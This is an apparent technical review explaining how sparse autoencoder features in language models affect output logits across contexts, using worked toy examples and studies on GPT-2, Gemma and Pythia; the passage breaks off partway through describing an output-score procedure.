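# Whether a sparse autoencoder feature moves a language model's output along one direction or several

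## What it means for a feature to act along one direction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Each dictionary entry is a feature. Many features have a recognisable trigger. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is active on every token after a punctuation mark. Researchers can also remove a feature from the model's activity, or add more of it, and see how the predictions change.

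A feature has one direction at the layer where the SAE sits, and that direction is fixed once training ends. The model produces its predictions many layers later. The feature still has one direction at that point if removing it shifts the predictions the same way in every prompt. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the most direct measurements date only from June and July 2026. This section explains what there is to measure.

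### From tokens to features

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each position in the text has a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2 model, the vector has 1,600 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, according to the post *interpreting GPT*. The vector is updated by a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

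After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix with one row per token, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable.

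The individual numbers in the residual stream mean little to a human reader, which is why researchers train SAEs. An SAE has two halves, which *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes in the usual way. The encoder converts the activation h (the residual-stream vector at one position) into a list of activation strengths, none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The decoder is linear. It rebuilds the activation by adding up directions, each multiplied by its strength:

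h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, a₁ is the strength of feature 1 in this context, and d₁ is its decoder direction. A context is a prompt and the position in it where the measurement is taken. Only the strengths change between contexts, because each feature's direction is fixed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) stresses that a standard SAE ties each feature to a single decoder direction, which is a poor fit when the represented concept needs several dimensions. A later section covers that case.

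Two interventions test what a feature does. Ablation sets an active feature's strength to zero and runs the rest of the model. Steering adds a chosen multiple α of the feature's decoder direction d to the activation h, giving h + αd, whether or not the feature was already active.

### One direction goes in

At the SAE itself, ablating a feature always changes the activation along one direction. This follows from the sum above. Setting feature j to zero removes only its term from the reconstruction, so the activation changes by exactly −ad, where a is the feature's strength and d is its decoder direction. For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8), ablation changes the activation by (−3, −4) in a context where the strength is 5, and by (−1.2, −1.6) where it is 2. The second change is shorter but points the same way. Because strengths are never negative, ablating the feature never moves the activation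 in the opposite direction.

The subtraction works only if both runs start from the reconstruction. No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly, so comparing the ablated reconstruction with the original activation would mix the effect of removing the feature with the SAE's error. Hoang and colleagues therefore run the model once from the full reconstruction and once from the reconstruction without the feature, and call the difference in logits the removal effect. In this report, that difference is the feature's logit effect in that context, a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. A feature's effect cloud is the set of its logit effects over many contexts.

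### How later layers turn one direction into many

For a small change in the activation, calculus gives the resulting change in the logits. The Jacobian J is a table of sensitivities: each entry is the rate at which one logit moves as one coordinate of the activation moves. Multiplying it by the change gives the logit effect to first order:

ablation: logit effect ≈ −a(c) J(c) d

steering: logit effect ≈ α J(c) d

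The letter c marks whatever depends on the context. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses the steering version to explain why some features might steer more consistently than others: the effect keeps its direction across contexts only if J(c)d does. The strength a(c) changes the size of the effect but not its direction, so to first order, all variation in direction comes from the Jacobian. If ablating a feature raises a token's logit in one prompt and lowers it in another, the later layers caused the reversal.

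How much the Jacobian varies depends on how strongly the remaining blocks respond to the push. Because each block adds to the running total, its own Jacobian is the identity matrix (the push passes through untouched) plus a matrix for the block's response. With two blocks left, whose responses are A(c) and B(c), and an output matrix U, multiplying out gives

J(c) = U + U A(c) + U B(c) + U B(c) A(c).

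The first term, applied to d, gives Ud: the decoder direction multiplied straight through the output matrix. This is the feature's token readout, and it is the same in every context. The other terms carry the push through one block or both, and each depends on what else is in the residual stream. If the blocks barely react, the effect cloud stays close to the token readout. If they react strongly, nothing in the algebra keeps it there. (Real models also normalise the final vector before the output matrix, a further context-dependent step that the next section measures.)

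Through attention, the effect of a push can depend on the content of the prompt. An attention block compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, assigns each earlier position a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. Pushing the current vector changes the weights. If more weight goes to the word after the last comma, the block might add "Paris" in one prompt and "seven" in another.

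*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) documents the first half of this process in Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models. Its authors steered single SAE features and recorded how attention scores on the tokens of the correct answer changed in later layers. One feature in layer 28 raised those scores in most of the next layer's attention heads that the authors class as important. A feature in layer 24 did the same, but with clearly more negative effects in the layer directly after the intervention. The authors chose these features as representative examples, and attention scores are not logits, but the experiment does show later layers responding to a fixed intervention.

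MLP blocks change the direction of a feature's effect in another way, because their neurons have thresholds. In a toy case, two neurons each pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. The first feeds the logit of token A, and the second feeds the logit of token B. Steering with a feature at strength 1 raises both inputs by 1.

The same push adds 1 to each neuron's input in all three contexts. In the first context, the inputs start at 3 and −5 and rise to 4 and −4, so only the first neuron's output changes, and the logit effect is (1, 0). In the second, the inputs start at −5 and 3, and the effect is (0, 1). In the third, both start at 3, and the effect is (1, 1).

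The reliability of the first-order approximation depends on the size of the perturbation. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) slightly perturbed intermediate activations and compared the change in prediction loss with first-order and second-order predictions. The two predictions nearly coincided, which supports the linear account for small perturbations. Ablating a strongly active feature may not be a small perturbation. In that case, the first-order formula can help explain why effects vary, but measuring them requires running the model.

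### The shapes an effect cloud can take

Suppose an experimenter has the logit effects of one feature in many contexts and wants to know how these vectors are distributed. The first step is to separate size from direction by dividing each vector by its length. The result is a vector of length 1, called the normalised effect. The discussion below concerns normalised effects.

If a feature's effects in different contexts nearly all point the same way, they form a directed ray, and only then does the feature act along one direction in the full sense. If they lie on one line but point both ways along it, they form an axis. The feature then changes the same contrast between tokens everywhere, but the context determines which side it favors. The effects may also fall into a few tight bundles, each with its own direction, as they would if the feature did one thing in program code and another in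 prose. They may instead spread through a low-dimensional subspace, where a few directions in combination account for nearly all of them and no bundles stand out. Or they may be diffuse, meaning that no small set of directions accounts for them.

The three effects in the toy case were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third has length 1.414, so normalising it gives (0.707, 0.707).

The simplest measure is the mean pairwise cosine. The cosine of two arrows of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first and second effects have cosine 0, and each has cosine 0.707 with the third, so the mean of the three pairs is 0.47. A ray would have a mean close to 1, so this cloud is not a ray, but a mean of 0.47 is not enough to determine what shape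 it is.

For that, one puts all the cosines into a similarity matrix, with each arrow's cosine with itself on the diagonal:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.707 |
| Context 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 |
| Context 3 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 2, 1 and 0. They divide the cloud's energy, the sum of the arrows' squared lengths (here 3), among perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures the most. We can check this without matrix algebra. The best single direction is the diagonal, (0.707, 0.707). The three arrows have components of 0.707, 0.707 and 1 along it, whose squares add up to 2. Along the perpendicular direction, (0.707, −0.707), their components are 0.707, −0.707 and 0, whose squares add up to 1. So the first direction holds 67% of the energy, and the two directions together hold all of it.

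The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues to measure how many dimensions the cloud occupies. It is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. If k dimensions share the energy equally, the ratio is k. For the toy cloud, whose eigenvalues are 2 and 1, it is (2 + 1)² / (2² + 1²) = 9/5 = 1.8, or a little less than two full dimensions.

Duan instead measures stability as the average cosine between each effect and the mean of all the effects. The toy cloud scores 0.80, because the mean lies along the diagonal and none of the three arrows is far from it. With many contexts and effects of similar size, this score is roughly the square root of the mean pairwise cosine. A score of 0.5 from Duan therefore corresponds to a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.25, and readers need to convert between the two when comparing studies. Duan also computes a version that ignores the sign of each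 cosine, so an effect that points directly against the mean counts as agreement. That version is suitable for an axis but not for a ray, because effects along a ray must all point the same way.

No single number identifies a shape. The following table applies the measures to idealised clouds of eight effects each.

| Shape | The eight effects | Mean pairwise cosine | Energy per direction | Participation ratio |
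|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | All identical | 1.00 | 100% | 1 |
| Axis | Four one way, four the opposite way | −0.14 | 100% | 1 |
| Two separate directions | Four along each of two perpendicular directions | 0.43 | 50%, 50% | 2 |
| Two-dimensional subspace | Spaced evenly around a circle | −0.14 | 50%, 50% | 2 |
| Diffuse | Each perpendicular to all the others | 0.00 | 12.5% in each of eight | 8 |

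The axis and the circle have the same mean cosine and can be distinguished only by their eigenvalues. The circle and the pair of bundles have the same eigenvalues, so the experimenter has to look for clusters to distinguish them. A low mean cosine therefore rules out only a ray. Hoang and colleagues combine measures like these with cut-offs into a labelling procedure, described in its own section below.

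Real spectra are less tidy, and some of the paper's constructed examples show what the participation ratio adds. In one, the first direction holds 91% of the energy and the second 8%. The participation ratio is 1.2 because the cloud is nearly a line, even though the two directions together hold 99% of the energy. A split of 50% and 45%, with the remainder spread over other directions, gives 2.2, and this cloud does use two dimensions. A split of 35%, 30%, 25% and 10% gives 3.5.

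The number of dimensions counted also cannot exceed the number of contexts in which the feature's effect is measured. Eight effects span at most eight dimensions, even if the feature's effects over all possible prompts would span more. Hoang and colleagues keep at most 64 contexts per feature, so they cannot find more than 64 dimensions for any feature.

### Size and strength are separate matters

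Normalising a feature's effects discards their sizes, which matter for steering. One constructed example is a feature whose effects in four contexts point the same way but have sizes 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10. It is a perfect ray by direction, even though it does almost nothing in three of the four contexts.

Part of this variation is expected under ablation, since a feature that is twice as active should have about twice the effect. The rest comes from the Jacobian. Mudarisov and colleagues divided directions in the residual stream into sensitive ones, which affect the model's predictions, and insensitive ones, which hardly do. At almost every layer, perturbations of equal size changed the output by orders of magnitude more along the sensitive directions. If a feature's decoder direction lies mostly along insensitive directions, its effect will be close to zero, and normalisation then gives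 this tiny and perhaps noisy effect the same weight as a large one.

The direction of a feature's effect can also change with the strength of the intervention, even within one context. In the first toy context, where the inputs start at 3 and −5, steering at strength 1 gives a logit effect of (1, 0). At strength 10, the first neuron's output rises by 10. The second neuron's input reaches 5, so its output rises by 5, and the logit effect is (10, 5), about 27 degrees from the effect at strength 1. A feature's effects could therefore lie along one ray across contexts at low strength, yet change direction in every context as the strength grows.

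Most measurements compare the direction of a feature's effect across contexts but not across strengths. Duan steers at strength 1 throughout the main experiments. In a supplementary test on GPT-2 small at strengths 0.5, 1 and 2, the features picked out as stable keep their advantage over the others. This test compares contexts at each strength, but it doesn't compare the direction at 0.5 with the direction at 2. Ablation mixes the two comparisons slightly, because the size of the push depends on the feature's activation, which varies between contexts.

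### Which ruler to use

All of this assumes that the cosine between two logit effects is a sensible measure of how similar they are. A known problem is that adding the same constant to every logit can change the cosine a great deal without changing any probability, because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

Adding the same number to every entry of an effect doesn't change its consequences for the predictions, but it can change the cosine between two effects. For example, in a vocabulary of four tokens, the effects (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) involve different tokens and have a cosine of 0. Adding 5 to every entry gives (6, 4, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 6, 4), which affect the predictions exactly as before but have a cosine of 0.98. Centring each effect before taking cosines, by subtracting its average over the vocabulary, removes this problem.

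There is reason to think that such shifts occur in practice. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, show that the average logit equals the dot product of the final vector with the average row of the output matrix. In trained models the rows tend to share a displacement, so their average is not zero, and a change in the final vector will usually move all the logits together by some amount. Even a small shared shift can dominate the raw inner product of two effects, which equals the centred inner product plus the vocabulary size times the product of the two average shifts. With the 50,304 tokens in their experiments, the shared shift adds about 503 to the inner product of two effects that each raise the average logit by 0.1, while raising the same ten tokens by 3 in both effects adds 90.

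Hoang and colleagues take uncentred cosines, so a shift common to all logits counts towards the similarity of two effects, or against it where the shifts have opposite signs. Their model, Gemma-2-2B, also passes each logit through a soft cap, 30 × tanh(logit/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. A small change to a logit of 20 therefore has only about two thirds the effect of the same change to a logit near zero. They measure effects before the cap, where the output is still a linear function of the final vector. In a check on a few features, differences after the cap departed from the linear ones by as much as 1.44. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the output probabilities exactly unchanged only if it is added after the cap, because the cap makes a uniform shift slightly uneven.

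Centring still weights every token equally, including the many thousands that have no realistic chance of coming next. Suppose tokens A and B each have a 50% probability. One effect raises A's logit by 1, lowers B's by 1 and raises the logits of a hundred very unlikely tokens by 1. Another effect changes A and B in the same way but raises the logits of a different hundred unlikely tokens by 1. The raw cosine between the two effects is 0.02, and centring hardly changes it, even though both effects change the predictions in practically the same way.

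The Fisher geometry that Mudarisov and colleagues use handles this case. It replaces the inner product of two effects with their covariance under the model's own next-token probabilities, so improbable tokens hardly count and a constant shift cancels out. By this measure, the two effects have a cosine of almost exactly 1. However, the measure changes with the context. Anyone comparing effects from two prompts with different predictions has to choose which prompt's probabilities to use, whereas logits offer one space for all contexts.

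Measuring changes in the probabilities can give yet another answer. If an SAE sat at the very end of the model, with only the output matrix after it, steering would change the logits identically in every context, along a perfect ray. The probabilities could still rise and then fall. For example, if three tokens have logits 0, 2 and 4, and each unit of steering adds 2, 1 and 0 to them respectively, the second token's probability rises from 12% to 33% at strength 2 and returns to 12% at strength 4, even though the logits move in a straight line throughout. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes this kind of "bump" in next-token probabilities, and suggests that it leaves a middle range of strengths in which the model favours the intended tokens before its predictions collapse onto a few of them.

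Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, found something similar in Gemma-3-4B. In a sentence where the model predicted words such as "maintain", they added to the final representation a direction meant to turn a verb into its third-person form. As the output shifted from "maintain" to "maintains", a good deal of probability went to unrelated words, including "to". They argue that distances between representations should be based on the output distributions and that Euclidean geometry is the wrong default. The practical consequence for effect clouds is narrower, in that anyone who claims a feature acts along one direction has to say which space that direction is in.

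### What the shape means for steering

People who want to steer with a feature usually try it on some prompts and hope that the result carries over to others. Duan notes that they tend to discover the side effects afterwards, by running the intervention on many inputs. The shape of the cloud determines how much those trials reveal about new prompts. If it is a directed ray, a handful of prompts is enough to learn which logits will rise and which will fall on the next one, and only the size of the change is unknown. If it is an axis, the affected tokens are still known, but the sign has to be checked on each new prompt. If it is a subspace of k dimensions, describing the effect on a new prompt takes k numbers, and somebody has to work out what in the prompt determines them.

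When a feature's effects are diffuse, past trials are little help in predicting which tokens it will move next. The feature may still be important, and its effects may even be predictable by other means. Hoang and colleagues give the example of a feature that helps the model copy a word from the prompt. It has to act on the logit of "apple" in one context and of "car" in another. No fixed direction in logit space describes that, although a person who had read the prompt could name the token each time.

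## A one-layer transformer and GPT-2 small: the first measurements

Researchers measured how SAE features affect the logits well before the 2026 studies compared the directions of those effects across contexts. A 2023 study used a one-layer transformer, which is so shallow that a feature's effect can hardly change direction. A 2024 study used GPT-2 small, where the direction can change more, but it measured how many tokens each feature affects, not the direction of the effect.

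### Logit weights in a one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a transformer with one attention block followed by one MLP block of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of those neurons, and focused mostly on one with 4,096 features.

After the point where the SAE sits in this model, a matrix W turns the 512 neuron outputs into a vector of 128 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream. The model then normalises the result and multiplies it by the output matrix U. No attention or MLP block follows, so the context-dependent terms A(c) and B(c) in the earlier formula for the Jacobian are absent. One reason for choosing such a small model was that its features have an approximately linear effect on the logits, which makes them easy to analyse.

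To see what a feature does, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its decoder direction by W, by a linear approximation of the normalisation, and by U. This gives one number per vocabulary token, which we called the token readout in the previous section and they call the feature's logit weights. They shifted each feature's weights to make the median zero, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In deeper models such as Gemma and Claude, more blocks follow the feature's layer, so the readout may not predict the feature's effect.

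One example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. Most of its logit weights are close to zero. A small, separate group of large positive weights belongs to Arabic characters and fragments of them, including two bytes that are each often the first half of an Arabic letter.

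Logit weights alone could overstate a feature's effect, for instance because the weights might be too small to matter or the linear approximation of the normalisation might be poor. Bricken and colleagues therefore ablated the feature. In a short text where it was active on every token, removing it made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. In their other examples, too, the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts, and the changes were larger where the feature was more active. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at its highest observed value, and let the model continue the text. They report that in tests of this kind the generated text matched their interpretation of the feature.

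In the ablation, the authors subtracted the feature's term from the original activation, not from the SAE's reconstruction. Both runs therefore include the SAE's error, and the activation changes by exactly −ad. They also removed the feature at every position at once. In a deeper model, the effects of these removals would mix, because later attention blocks carry information between positions. In this one-layer model, the MLP output at each position affects only the prediction at that position.

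The ablation displays show how removing the feature changes the likelihood of the actual next token at each position. They confirm that the feature helps the model predict Arabic, but they don't show the direction of the whole logit effect. The evidence for that direction comes from the architecture.

### One direction by construction

Because of this model's architecture, any direction in the space of neurons, even a random one, would move the output along nearly one direction. The fact that a feature does so is therefore no evidence that the SAE found anything special. But Bricken and colleagues found that the feature's fixed output direction makes sense. They had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each feature and then judge, from the explanation alone, whether given tokens were ones the feature should promote. Half of the tokens came from the top of the feature's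 logit weights and half were random, so guessing would score 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for individual neurons.

A feature in the one-layer model also can't promote different words in different contexts, because no later block exists to change its effect. The 512-feature dictionary has a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-feature dictionary has narrower features for "the", including one for machine-learning text that promotes "dataset" and "classifier" and one for abstract algebra and topology that promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". A single feature could promote all of these words everywhere, but the dictionary needs separate features to promote "denominator" in one text and "classifier" in another. In a deeper model, later layers could make that distinction for a single feature.

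Bricken and colleagues note that the one-layer model's linear structure makes linear features more likely, and that their results may therefore carry over less well to models with more layers.

### What the normalisation leaves over

The effect is only nearly one fixed direction, because the model normalises the final vector before computing the logits. The important step is division by a number r, proportional to the vector's length. Normalisation also subtracts the mean and rescales each coordinate by a fixed amount, but those operations are linear, so we can fold them into U.

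Let x be the final vector before normalisation. The feature contributes aw to it, where a is the feature's activation and w = Wd. Let t = Uw be the fixed token readout, and let r′ be the divisor after the feature is gone. Then:

logits before removal: z = Ux / r

logits after removal: z′ = U(x − aw) / r′ = (r/r′) z − (a/r′) t

logit effect: z′ − z = (r/r′ − 1) z − (a/r′) t

(Some models add a constant bias during normalisation. It cancels from the effect, and z here means the logits without it.)

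The effect is a multiple of z plus a multiple of t, so it lies in the plane they span. The readout t is the same in every context, while z is the context's logits. The planes for different contexts therefore all contain the line through t but can otherwise differ. If removing the feature shortens the final vector, r/r′ is greater than 1, and the removal amplifies the predictions the model was already making.

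A toy model with three tokens shows how large this is. Suppose the final vector has three coordinates and length r, and each logit is 10 times the matching coordinate divided by r. The feature contributes (3, 0, 0) in each of two contexts, so its readout involves only token A.

In the first context, the final vector is (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and the logits are (6, 8, 0). Removing the feature leaves (0, 4, 0), with length 4, and the logits become (0, 10, 0), so the effect is (−6, 2, 0). The formula gives the same answer. Here r/r′ − 1 is 0.25 and a/r′ is 0.75, so the effect is 0.25 × (6, 8, 0) − 0.75 × (10, 0, 0) = (−6, 2, 0).

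In the second context, the final vector is (3, 0, 4), and the effect is (−6, 0, 2). Removing a feature that writes only to token A therefore raises token B in one context and token C in the other. The cosine between the two effects is 36/40, or 0.9.

With 64 such contexts, each with a different second token, every pair of effects would have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Together the effects would span 64 dimensions, but the best single direction would capture 90% of their energy and the participation ratio would be 1.2, so the feature would move the output mostly along one direction.

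In the toy model, removing the feature shortens the final vector by 20%. If it shortened the vector by 5%, the same construction would give a cosine of 0.975. For small removals, the two terms combine to give an effect of −a/r times the readout of the part of w that is perpendicular to x. If w has a cosine of 0.1 with x, that part is within 6 degrees of w, and at a cosine of 0.5 the angle is 30 degrees. These are angles in the residual stream, and multiplying by U can widen or narrow them. If w points exactly along x, removing some of it changes nothing, because the division restores the vector to its previous length.

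### How large the normalisation effect is in practice

The most useful measurements come from work on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives the same two-term formula for the logit of the correct next token. The paper studies self-repair, in which the rest of a model partly compensates for the loss of a component. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so a head in the last layer has only the final normalisation after it, like a feature in the one-layer model.

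For one such head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer. Setting the head's output to zero shortened the final vector on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text shortened the vector on 91% of them. Their explanation is that where a head strongly promotes the right token, other components of the model probably promote it too, so the head's output points partly along the final vector and removing it shortens that vector.

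Even a small change in length can matter, because the formula multiplies it by the full logits. With r/r′ = 1.02, two tokens whose logits differ by 10 move apart by another 0.2. Rushing and Nanda regard a head's own contribution as significant above about 1 logit, so 0.2 is not negligible. They also found that removing a last-layer head can shorten the vector by around 5%, which raises the ratio to about 1.05 and moves the same two tokens apart by 0.5.

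The normalisation can reverse the sign of the effect on a token. Suppose a component adds 0.5 to a token whose logit is 15, and removing the component gives r/r′ = 1.05. Losing the contribution lowers the logit by 0.525, but the rescaling raises it by 0.75, so the logit rises by 0.225. Rushing and Nanda saw such reversals when they set a last-layer head in Pythia-160M to zero.

Across several models, they estimate that the normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head matters most. They treat this as a rough indication. The individual values were so erratic that they capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they note that the average could partly reflect a minority of cases in which the offset exceeds the whole contribution. One SAE feature may be a much smaller part of the final vector than a head's entire output, so the normalisation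 may matter less for it, but neither study measured this effect for features.

An experimenter can also remove the normalisation effect by recording the mean and divisor of every normalisation step in the intact model and reusing them when running the ablated one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in GPT-2 small to study attention heads whose contribution grows when certain other heads are missing. With the divisors frozen, the known backup heads kept 81% of their measured growth, so roughly a fifth of it depended on rescaling. In the one-layer model, freezing the divisor sets r′ equal to r, and the term with z disappears. The effect is then −(a/r)t in every context, so it always lies exactly on one ray.

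### The long tail of small effects

A ray's direction can still involve thousands of tokens. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and looked for the counterpart of each feature. The Arabic feature and its counterpart are active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91, but their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Arabic characters stand out in both sets of weights, but the many other tokens in the vocabulary have small weights that look like noise, which lowers the correlation.

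Another pair of features responds to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations and predicts the full stop that follows. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop has a large weight in both models. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's effect on a token may not matter if other parts of the model have already made that token implausible.

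These small weights make it harder to count the tokens a feature moves, but within a single model they don't scatter the feature's effects, because they are part of the fixed readout.

### Counting the tokens that a feature moves

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made such a count for GPT-2 small in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They reasoned that if a model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should be rarely active and have a sparse effect on the output. Their SAEs keep the k most active features at each position and set the rest to zero. They placed the SAEs about three quarters of the way through the network, so several blocks remained to transform each feature's effect.

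They ablated the active features one at a time and recorded the change in every logit at 16 positions, which were the position of the ablation and later ones. At each position they subtracted the median change. This removes a shift common to all logits, as subtracting the mean would, but distorts sparse effects less. If an effect raises one logit out of five by 10, the median change is 0 and the result is still (10, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the mean gives (8, −2, −2, −2, −2), which makes every logit appear to change.

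They then joined the 16 lists of changes into one long vector and computed

(L1/L2)² = (sum of absolute values)² / (sum of squares).

If m entries have the same size and the rest are zero, the ratio is m. For (3, 3, 0, 0), it is 36/18 = 2. For (3, 1, 0, 0), it is 16/10 = 1.6, since the second token's logit changes less than the first's. The formula is the participation ratio with absolute logit changes in place of the eigenvalues. Gao and colleagues describe the result as an effective number of tokens affected. Dividing it by the vector's length, the vocabulary size times 16, gives a fraction between 0 and 1.

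For SAE features, the fraction was 10–14%. Ablating individual coordinates of the residual stream gave about 60%. A vector of normally distributed random numbers would score 2/π, or about 64%, so removing a single coordinate affects the logits almost as broadly as random noise would.

Gao and colleagues call the feature effects sparse in an absolute sense, but 10–14% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at each of the 16 positions. A typical feature may noticeably move fewer tokens than that, because the ratio is sensitive to long tails like those in the one-layer model. If an effect raises one token by 10 and shifts 10,000 others by 0.05 each, the sum of absolute values is 510, the sum of squares is 125, and the effective number of tokens is 510²/125, or about 2,080.

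The fraction also combines tokens and positions, so a low score can mean that an effect is limited to a few positions rather than to a few tokens. A feature that moved every token in the vocabulary by the same amount, up or down, but at only one of the 16 positions, would score 1/16, or about 6%, and look sparser than the features in the study.

SAEs with a larger k had sparser effects until k = 512, where the trend reversed. GPT-2 small's residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so a limit of 512 active features does little to make an SAE selective. Gao and colleagues found that at this setting many features were active on a large share of tokens. They compared such solutions to principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and found the features noticeably harder to interpret.

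In a separate comparison of layers with k fixed at 32, SAEs in later layers had sparser effects. This may be because each additional block spreads a feature's effect over more tokens, or because early and late features differ. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Few tokens or few dimensions

We can't tell from these percentages whether a feature acts along one direction, because the (L1/L2)² ratio describes one logit effect at a time, while dimension is a property of many effects together. Two constructed features in a vocabulary of eight tokens show how much the ratio and the dimension can differ. For simplicity, the effects cover a single position.

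| Context | Feature that moves two tokens, different ones each time | Feature that moves every token in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) | (3, 3, 3, 3, −3, −3, −3, −3) |
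| (L1/L2)² in each context | 2 | 8 |
| Fraction of the vocabulary | 25% | 100% |
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1 |

The feature that moves two tokens at a time has the sparser effects, but they share no direction across contexts, and each new context with a new pair of tokens would add another dimension. The feature that moves all eight tokens is a perfect directed ray, meaning its effects always point the same way, even though it has the worst possible sparsity score.

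Sparsity does limit dimension when the tokens are the same in every context. If all of a feature's effects involve the same five tokens, they span at most five dimensions, however many prompts the experimenter tries. Gao and colleagues mention two features in GPT-2 small that probably differ in this respect. One is active inside quotation marks and promotes the few tokens that close them, which don't depend on what the quotation is about. The other helps to copy capitalised phrases. When the first word of an earlier phrase comes up again, this feature promotes the word that came next in that phrase, which differs from text to text. These observations are informal, and Gao and colleagues give no separate sparsity scores for the two features, but both could have low scores.

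The ratio cannot distinguish such features because it stays the same if we shuffle the tokens or flip the signs of the changes, and either operation can completely change an effect's direction. Finding the dimension requires comparing the full vectors from many contexts. Gao and colleagues' procedure produces those vectors, but their metric reduces each one to a single number before they can be compared.

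## Gemma and Claude features whose token readouts do or do not predict their effects

Researchers often summarize what a feature does by the ten or twenty tokens at the top of its token readout (its decoder direction times the output matrix). In the one-layer model, this summary is nearly exact. In a deeper model, it is a prediction that the feature will promote the same tokens in every context, regardless of what the later blocks do to its effect. Experiments on Google's Gemma-2 models and at Anthropic have tested parts of this prediction.

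### Readouts that describe the input

Many readouts are an assortment of unrelated tokens. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the features whose readouts are coherent. They classed a readout as coherent if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding (the vector that represents a token at the model's input) and if it concentrates on few tokens. On average, 24% of the features in a layer passed this test in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Changing the test's cut-offs changes the percentages but hardly affects this pattern.

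The high share of coherent readouts in early layers is surprising, since those features' effects must still pass through the most blocks. Liu and Deng attribute it to Gemma using the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. If an early feature detects the word "primary" and its decoder direction is close to that word's embedding, multiplying that direction by the output matrix gives "primary" again. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices, and its share of coherent readouts starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer. A clear readout in an early layer of Gemma may therefore show what activates the feature but little about its effect.

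### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defined two scores that separate features whose token readouts predict their effects from features whose readouts do not. Both scores use the top 20 tokens of the feature's readout.

For the input score, they collected up to 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that appear among the 20.

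The output score takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record the probability of every token.
2. Run it again with the feature amplified, by adding ten times the activation of the most active feature at that point.
3. Find the readout token that now ranks highest. If its probability is p, its rank is r and the vocabulary has V tokens, compute (1 − r/V) × p.
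4. Subtract the same quantity for the run without amplification.

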